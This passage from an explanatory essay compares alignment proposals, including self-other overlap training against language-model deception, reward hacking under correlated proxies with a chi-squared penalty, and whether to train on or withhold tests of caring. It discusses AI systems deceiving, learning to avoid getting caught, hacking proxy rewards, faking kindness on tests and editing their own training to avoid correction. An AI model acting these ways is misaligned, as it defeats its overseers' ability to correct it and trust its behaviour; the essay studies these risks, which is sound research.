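Such a map might settle a disagreement between Byrnes and Cannell about why people enjoy looking at certain landscapes. In *My take on Jacob Cannell’s take on AGI safety*, Byrnes suggests that people enjoy these views because an innate function F of the visual signal takes a high value. He thinks the superior colliculus computes F, and that F is much too simple to detect trees or water, so an abstract painting might also give F a high value. Cannell thinks curiosity explains these preferences without F. Evidence about which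 pictures people hang on their walls didn't resolve the argument, since both theories fit almost any picture. Byrnes thinks that working out F would take a heroic effort, detailed data on the wiring of the human superior colliculus, or both.

A wiring map wouldn't be a reward function, though. It would have to show how strongly cells influence one another, and many cells communicate through neuropeptides, which don't simply follow the wiring. Researchers would still need experiments to find out what each circuit responds to. The map would also take a lot of money and time, and its value for AI safety depends on what kind of AI people build. The result would have an obvious use in a system that learns from reward as the brain does, but not in a language model that learns mainly by predicting text.

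Byrnes forecasts superintelligent brain-like AI in 5 to 25 years, though he adds that it could be more or less. In 2022, Cannell put the chance of human-level AI by 2032 at 75%. On either forecast, a map that took several decades to make might come too late.

### Growing a value without locating the concept

Turner and Pope doubt that the genome locates abstract concepts, so they don't think AI designers necessarily have to locate them either. In shard theory, a value is a learned influence on decisions that is active only in some situations, and reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it. In Turner's 2022 example, a designer who wants an AI to value diamonds therefore has to reward it when thoughts about diamonds are guiding its behaviour, but doesn't need a direct connection to its concept of a diamond.

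Byrnes describes the method as guessing what a young AI is thinking in various situations and timing the rewards to encourage the right motives. A trainer might proceed like this:

1. She lets the AI learn to recognise and predict objects, so that it has a concept of "diamond" before the rewards begin.
2. She puts it in rooms with a diamond and rewards it when it approaches the diamond.
3. She varies the size, colour and position of the diamond and adds glass copies, so that "shiny thing" or "the far corner" would earn less reward.
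4. She puts it in new situations and checks whether it still goes for the diamond when something else looks more like what earned reward in training.

The trainer doesn't need to know which units represent diamonds, but she must know what the AI is probably thinking, which she can't see directly. If the AI approaches the diamond because it expects her to be pleased, the reward strengthens its interest in pleasing her. A reward can easily strengthen the wrong motive, as it did in the CoinRun agent that ran past the coin. Moving the coin in a few levels helped, which supports the third step, but the researchers could do this because they knew which two goals to separate.

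The best evidence for this approach is that most people come to care about their families, but designers can't learn from this which rewards and experiences are necessary. Byrnes describes Turner's plan as more than trial and error but less than a theory that gives strong reasons to expect success. The plan at least lets designers anticipate some ways training could fail and test for them.

### Making self and other more alike

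Some brain areas respond both to a person's own pain and to someone else's. This overlap is greater in exceptionally altruistic people and smaller in people with psychopathic traits, who are more likely to deceive and manipulate others. In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (2024), Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues at AE Studio drew on this empathy research to ask whether more overlap would also make an AI more honest.

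They train a language model on pairs of inputs that differ mainly in whether they refer to the model or to someone else. For example, one might ask where *you* would look for a key, and the other where *Bob* would look for it. The program runs the model on both and records the internal activity each time, A_self and A_other. Training then changes the weights to reduce

D(A_self, A_other)

where D measures how different the two lists are. If D is the average squared difference, then A_self = (2, 1, 0) and A_other = (0, 1, 1) give (4 + 0 + 1) / 3 ≈ 1.7, and identical lists give 0.

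This is an unusually simple way to avoid the problem of unpredictable addresses. Both lists come from the same place in the same network, so the programmer can compare them entry by entry without knowing what any entry represents. She uses ordinary words to mark the difference between self and other.

According to *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, the share of deceptive answers from the language model Mistral 7B fell from 95.2% to 15.9%, with no observed loss of general ability. Agents trained by reinforcement learning also became significantly less deceptive. *Reducing LLM deception at scale with self-other overlap fine-tuning*, a follow-up post by Carauleanu, de Lucena and colleagues (March 2025), summarises results from the same paper, so it isn't independent confirmation.

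The result for the language model comes from a scenario in which someone wants to steal an object and the model recommends a room to look in. The researchers count the answer as deceptive if the model sends the thief to the room with the less valuable object, but many kind and generally honest people would also send the thief there. The training clearly changed how the model answers such questions, but the test can't show that the model came to care about anyone.

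The model may also have learned something narrower than empathy. If it processes "where would Bob look?" like "where would you look?", it may give Bob the answer it would use itself. In the discussion of *Self-Other Overlap*, the 2024 post that introduced the method, the lead researcher said that the two inputs in a pair should differ as little as possible beyond the words for self and other. He added that training on such pairs changes how the model represents meaning. Broader tests are needed to find out whether this change also affects lies that have nothing to do with rooms or thieves.

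Too much overlap would be harmful. An assistant has to remember that the user is allergic to nuts and it isn't, or that it knows something she doesn't. If D were 0 for every pair of inputs, the model couldn't represent these differences. Training therefore has to preserve some differences, but D doesn't identify which ones. Overlap also doesn't determine whose interests should count for more when two people's interests conflict, whereas Cannell's weights and Byrnes's signal for friends and enemies at least provide a way to represent this.

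### How far the tests reach

The proposals require different things of the designer and have gone through very different amounts of testing.

| Proposal | What the designer supplies | What has to be true | Evidence from trained AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cannell | A drive for the agent's own empowerment and a proxy for that of others | The proxy finds the agent's model of others, in simulation and in reality | Helpful assistants in simple games, without a learned world model to search |
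| Byrnes | A reward function based on human social drives | Researchers can work out the drives, and they still produce kindness in an AI | None yet for the social drives themselves |
| Turner and Pope | Rewards and experiences | The designer can guess which thoughts a reward will strengthen | CoinRun and similar experiments, where rewards often taught the wrong goal |
| AE Studio | A penalty on differences between self and other | Overlap reduces deception in general | Fewer deceptive answers in a few scenarios |

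AE Studio has the most direct results but the narrowest goal, which was to make a model deceive less, not to select a concept of another person's good. Franzmeyer and colleagues built assistants that pursued something like another agent's good, but the researchers programmed in whom to help and what to maximise.

An experiment could test the central idea by combining parts of both. Researchers could train an agent to predict a simulated world containing other characters, and give it a crude innate detector for signs that a character is in trouble, such as a red face. They would connect the detector to the agent's reward through a readout, as in the example of the chick. After training, they could hide the faces of some characters in trouble and paint the faces of some comfortable characters red. An agent that helped the hidden characters and ignored the painted ones would have learned to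 respond to more than the proxy. The experiment would need only a world in which trouble and red faces usually, but not always, occur together, and would not require knowledge of the human brain or human-level AI.

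## Keeping the signal tied to the concept as the agent learns and optimises

If the agent in the red-face experiment helps characters in trouble even when it can't see their faces, its readout responds to the right concept. But as the agent keeps learning, the activity that represents "in trouble" may change. The agent also keeps looking for ways to get more reward, and some of these may trigger the readout without helping anyone.

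### Frozen and updating readouts

In Byrnes's sketch of imprinting, a gosling's readout for "mother" learns between 13 and 16 hours after hatching and then never changes. A commenter doubted that this would work for long. In three hours, the gosling can't learn everything useful about its mother, such as her smell and all her calls. Human parents would have a similar problem, because a baby soon stops looking like a baby. The rest of the brain also keeps learning, so the code for "mother" may change until the readout's fixed weights no longer match it. The commenter thought this would matter most in an AI that learns quickly.

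For example, suppose two units in the gosling's brain represent its mother. When the readout freezes, their activity is (1, 0) and the readout's weights are (1, 0), so its output is 1. Later learning shifts the activity in four steps:

| Activity for "mother" | Output of the frozen readout |
|---|---|
| (0.96, 0.28) | 0.96 |
| (0.84, 0.54) | 0.84 |
| (0.66, 0.75) | 0.66 |
| (0.42, 0.91) | 0.42 |

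If the gosling follows whatever gives an output above 0.5, it stops following its mother after the fourth step, although it still recognises her.

Byrnes replied that a readout could train on its own high-confidence outputs. Whenever its confidence that the mother is in view exceeds 95%, it adjusts itself to raise that confidence to 100%. In the example, the brain could replace the weights with the current activity whenever the output exceeds 0.95. The activity at each step then produces an output of 0.96 with the latest weights, so the readout keeps up with the drift.

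But if another goose produces an output of 0.96 even once, the brain replaces the weights with that goose's pattern. If the mother's pattern then shifts once more, away from the other goose's, the mother's output could fall to 0.84, too low to correct the mistake. Byrnes wasn't sure whether his rule would keep the readout on the mother or gradually make it respond to odd patterns in noise. He saw no independent source of correct labels that would settle the question.

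The commenter suggested using one sense to teach another. Once the readout recognises the mother by sight, the brain can use that recognition as a label to learn her call and her smell. Mistakes would still spread from one sense to the next, but a goose that looks like the mother but sounds different would at least give the brain a reason to doubt that it is her.

Byrnes also thought that drift might not be a serious problem for brains, because they seem less prone than artificial networks to catastrophic forgetting, in which new learning erases old. If the readout did stop working, an adolescent goose might switch to another innate mechanism, such as a liking for very familiar geese. A developer would have to build any such replacement.

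### Correcting desires too little or too much

*Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (Byrnes, 2025) describes a similar choice for all of an agent's desires. Byrnes expects a brain-like AI to have one algorithm that learns about the world and another that adjusts its desires to fit its reward. For example, a person who hears that Kampala is the capital of Uganda learns a fact without changing her desires, but she gains a new desire if she tries a hobby and enjoys it.

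The longer the second algorithm runs, the better the AI's desires fit the reward function, including its mistakes, which is called over-sculpting. If human feedback is part of the reward, an over-sculpted AI might kidnap people's families to make them give good feedback. If the developer stops the updates, the result is under-sculpting, where the AI keeps the desires it has at that point, which may depend on the order of its experiences or even on its random starting weights. Byrnes counts goal misgeneralization as an example of under-sculpting.

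Stopping early can help when the intended concept has a head start, as "mother" did over "large moving thing" during the chick's short critical period. Byrnes doubts that the desire a developer wants will usually have such a head start. For example, "don't mislead people" and "don't get caught misleading people" both require the AI to model what people believe, but getting caught has an immediate, visible result because people get annoyed. He therefore expects the AI to learn "don't get caught" first, in which case stopping early would preserve the wrong desire.

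He thinks stopping only some updates is more promising. In his account of human compassion, the readout that recognises people updates only when innate detectors indicate that a person is present. He illustrates this with a thought experiment in which a supernatural being offers him a bubble tea for his wife if he lets it destroy a planet of happy aliens. The planet is too far away to ever affect him, and nobody will find out. He would refuse because he finds the thought of the aliens' suffering unpleasant. His compassion responds to that thought even though he has never met an alien, and getting away with things when nobody is there doesn't weaken this response. In contrast, an AI whose reward depends only on its visible behaviour learns that breaking rules is rewarded as long as nobody notices.

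Selective updating can also keep mistakes from being corrected. If a woman's readout for danger responds to spiders, and its output triggers the fear it is supposed to predict, the fear seems to confirm the prediction, so she may stay afraid even after seeing thousands of harmless spiders. The blogger Scott Alexander calls this a trapped prior.

A commenter on *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* argued that compassion often fails even when the person suffering is in plain view. Until the 18th century, the commenter wrote, almost nobody objected to slavery, though many people saw slaves suffer every day. This overstates the case, but it suggests that innate compassion needs help from culture and argument. If so, a readout updated only in the presence of people would preserve only part of what a developer wants.

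The AI may also take control of its own updates. Byrnes has never smoked because he doesn't want to start wanting cigarettes, and an AI that understood its own training could likewise avoid situations that would change its desires, or edit its own code. Such control would be welcome if the AI already cared about people, but dangerous if it cared about something else and wanted to avoid correction.

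### Values after an ontology shift

Pope isn't very worried about ontology shifts, because he thinks a learner always has many ways of describing the world and uses different ones in different situations. A vet may think of her own dog as a companion, as a patient with bad kidneys and as an animal that needs walking twice a day. By the time she learns about atoms, her affection for the dog has already had to carry over between many such descriptions. She will also rarely think of the dog as a pile of atoms, because that wouldn't help her with anything. Pope adds that religions and political ideologies change people's morals more than physics does, although they aren't especially good at predicting the world. So he sees little sign that better predictions undermine people's values.

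Leo Gao, the commenter who proposed searching with stored examples, agrees that human values usually survive new knowledge. But he expects a much more capable AI to drop many human concepts, such as a fair coin.

Pope's explanation depends on the old descriptions remaining useful. People still think of their friends as friends partly because nobody can predict a friend's behaviour from her cells. An AI that could might stop using the concept in its plans, and a value attached to "friend" would then stop affecting them. The AI would presumably still need the concept to follow a conversation, but it could understand the word without caring about anyone's friends. Evidence from people can't settle whether this would happen, since no person has ever been able to predict behaviour that way.

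Byrnes is more pessimistic than Pope. In 2023 he described a plan to find a concept such as "human flourishing" inside an AI, make it strongly desirable, and prevent other desires from outweighing it. He now doubts this would work, because a concept is a loose bundle of associations that changes as the AI learns. Suppose the AI could talk an unhappy religious fundamentalist out of his faith. Doing so fits some associations of "flourishing" and conflicts with others. A person would think it over and consult her own moral feelings. An AI without those feelings might form a preference more or less at random, or dislike every option and do nothing. It might also replace the muddled concept with new ones that have no value attached, and become indifferent.

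He thinks people underestimate this danger because "flourishing" partly means "good". When someone asks whether a strange future counts as flourishing, she is really asking whether she approves of it, so the concept seems to her to cover new cases well.

The commenter who brought up slavery replied that Anthropic's Claude Opus already reasons sensibly about unfamiliar moral questions. They added that it is unclear how well people do this themselves, since an ancient Egyptian would probably find today's morality appalling. Byrnes had already responded to the first point by arguing that the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it, so the strange scenarios people put to chatbots aren't truly new to them. He conceded on the second point that he might have been thinking about the problem the wrong way.

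A developer could instead look for a concept with sharp boundaries. Byrnes says the concept must stay sharp in every future the AI could bring about, it must be safe for a powerful AI to pursue single-mindedly, and an AI that pursues it must help protect people from other, dangerous AIs. He knows of no concept that meets all three conditions.

### When the agent maximises the signal

A signal can stop tracking its target even if no concept changes, because the agent may find behaviour that breaks the correlation between them. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) use this idea to define reward hacking in *Correlated Proxies*. Skalse and colleagues had earlier found that a proxy is impossible to hack essentially only if it is a multiple of the true reward, which is hardly ever the case.

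Let R be the true reward and P the proxy. The definition starts from a base policy, some ordinary way of behaving, such as the way people normally drive. P is a correlated proxy if, over the situations and actions that occur under the base policy,

r = average of [ (P − mean of P)/σ_P · (R − mean of R)/σ_R ]

is greater than 0, where σ_P and σ_R are the standard deviations of P and R. Let J(π, R) be the average true reward that an agent earns with policy π, with later rewards counting for less. Reward hacking occurs when the agent optimises π for P and ends up with

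J(π, R) < J(base, R)

In other words, the designer would have done better to leave the agent with its ordinary behaviour.

In one of their simulations, a few self-driving cars share a motorway with human drivers. The true reward is a short total travel time, and the proxy is average speed. In normal traffic, a higher average speed means a shorter total travel time. When the cars learned to maximise average speed, they blocked the slip roads, so traffic on the motorway moved freely while everyone on the slip roads waited indefinitely.

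An innate proxy could fail in the same way. Suppose an AI looks after an old man. The proxy is his smiles and the true reward is his wellbeing, and each is either 0 or 1. The last three columns show how often each situation occurs if the AI behaves as usual, cheers him up, or threatens him until he smiles.

| Situation | P | R | Usual | Cheers him up | Threatens him |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling and well | 1 | 1 | 45% | 90% | 0% |
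| Smiling but unwell | 1 | 0 | 5% | 10% | 100% |
| Well but not smiling | 0 | 1 | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Unwell and not smiling | 0 | 0 | 45% | 0% | 0% |

With the usual behaviour, P and R both average 0.5, and their correlation r is 0.8. Cheering him up and threatening him both raise P to 1, so the proxy doesn't distinguish them. But cheering him up raises R to 0.9, while threatening him lowers it to 0.

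The remedy is to penalise the agent for bringing about situations that are rare under the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues measure this with the chi-squared divergence:

χ² = sum of (new share)² / (usual share) − 1

For cheering him up, this is 0.81/0.45 + 0.01/0.05 − 1 = 1. For threats, it is 1/0.05 − 1 = 19. The agent then maximises

J(π, P) − λ√χ², where λ = σ_P · √(1 − r²)

Here λ is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. The usual behaviour scores 0.5, cheering him up scores 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, and threats score 1 − 0.3 × √19, or about −0.3. The agent now prefers to cheer him up, although nobody has told it how he feels.

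They also prove that the gain in true reward, measured in standard deviations, is at least

(1/r) · [ gain in P, in standard deviations − √((1 − r²) · χ²) ]

Cheering him up raises P by one standard deviation, so the guarantee is (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5 standard deviations. His wellbeing must rise to at least 0.75, and it actually rises to 0.9. The guarantee doesn't cover situations that never occur under the base policy.

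Chatbot developers already use a related penalty, but it compares the probabilities of the agent's choices at each step, not the situations that result. It therefore misses small changes that add up. In a simulation of diabetes treatment where the proxy penalised the cost of insulin, an agent that gave slightly less insulin than usual at each step eventually pushed the patient's blood sugar far outside the healthy range.

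The researchers tested both penalties in five settings. The figures are true rewards, so higher is better:

| Setting | Base policy | Proxy alone | Usual penalty | χ² on situations and actions | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Diabetes (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
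| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Training on the proxy alone produced a policy worse than the base policy in every case, and the χ² penalty always prevented this. The penalty recovered about 86% of the difference in performance between the base policy and a policy trained on the true reward in the diabetes simulation, but only about 11% in the pandemic simulation. For the chatbot, which gives a single answer, the two penalties differ only in their formula, and the gain was small. These results are for the best strength of each penalty, which a designer can find only by measuring the true reward. However, the χ² penalty worked over a wider range of strengths, so a designer who had to guess would run less risk with it.

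Byrnes considers this line of research largely unrelated to his own problem, because the penalty restricts what an agent does rather than what it wants. He also expects that a useful AI will have to invent strategies nobody has tried before, if only to stop dangerous AIs without such restrictions, and a penalty on unusual situations would rule those strategies out. The penalty is therefore better suited to an AI whose job people already do acceptably, like driving or prescribing insulin, than to the powerful planner Byrnes has in mind.

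### Training on a proxy or keeping it for testing

A designer may have a second good proxy, such as a test that only an agent who cares about others is likely to pass. She can reward the agent for passing, or keep the test secret and use it to check the finished agent. If she trains on the test, agents may learn to pass it without caring about anyone, so a pass would be weaker evidence that an agent cares. Cannell would hide his agents' scores from them for this reason.

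Even so, it isn't always better to hold the test back. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an agent is caring, given that it passed, are

odds after passing = (pass rate of caring agents / pass rate of others) · odds before the test

Suppose one training run in ten produces a caring agent, so the odds are 1 to 9. If caring agents pass the test 90% of the time and others pass 10% of the time, a pass multiplies the odds by 9, which makes them even, so an agent that passes has a 50% chance of being caring. On average, it takes between five and six training runs to get an agent that passes.

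If she trains on the test and every agent passes, she can no longer use it to identify the caring ones, but the training may have changed how many there are. If their share has risen from 10% to 30%, she would have done better to hold the test back. If it has risen to 60%, training on the test was better, and she needed only one run.

When the agent is tested probably matters a great deal. A young agent may be unable to fake kindness, so rewarding it for passing a test of kindness may make it kind. An agent that already has other goals and understands the test may learn only to hide those goals. Some tests would do harm at any stage. For example, a designer who rewards agents for confessing few mistakes favours agents that lie about their mistakes over those that admit them.

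Holding the test back also costs more than the formula suggests, because training runs designed by the same team with the same ideas aren't independent. Five failures in a row suggest that the true share of caring agents is lower than one in ten, and even if it is zero, one run in ten will still pass. One participant in a debate about this therefore advises using good tests on cheap trial runs to find out which training methods to abandon, rather than training expensive systems until one happens to pass.

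### How much failure is acceptable

Evolution could succeed without a method that works in every brain. One commenter on Turner's essay pointed out that some people choose celibacy or become too absorbed in something else to start a family, and that this doesn't matter as long as enough others have children. Contraception also separates sexual desire from its evolutionary function. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* still counts humans as a success because it judges only by reproductive success, and it puts humans near the all-time record. It says that evolution built in many layers of protection, and that their failure in many individuals, perhaps even most, is irrelevant to the species.

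An AI developer may not be able to accept such a failure rate. If a design produces a caring mind nine times out of ten, a village of such minds will probably cope with the exceptions. But a developer who trains one system and runs a million copies of it has a one in ten chance that none of them care. The commenter suggested, as a crazy and probably bad idea, building many AIs of similar power that fail independently, so that most of them care. With three such AIs, the chance that at least two care would be about 97%. But AIs trained by similar methods on similar data would tend to fail together, and a caring majority is of little use if a single AI can do irreversible harm.

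Turner replied with an argument, which he credited to Pope, that the differences between people are encouraging. If 1,024 random people were ranked by how much they care about others, the person at the top would care far more than the one in the middle. Picking one person out of 1,024 takes only 10 bits of selection (2¹⁰ = 1,024), so modest selection among the genes and experiences that shape people's values should produce much more caring people. If caring were very difficult to build into a mind, Turner would expect people to differ in it much less, just as they hardly differ in their ability to fly by flapping their arms.

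The commenter objected that minds picked at random from all possible minds would differ even more than people do, yet choosing the best of 1,024 wouldn't help, because probably none of them would care about anyone. Selection works on people because they already care more than a random mind would. The commenter is right that Turner's argument depends on this. A developer can therefore use selection only to improve a method that already produces some caring agents.

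To select for caring, she would also have to measure it. Among 1,024 candidates, the one that scores highest on a test of kindness may be the kindest, or it may be the best at appearing kind.
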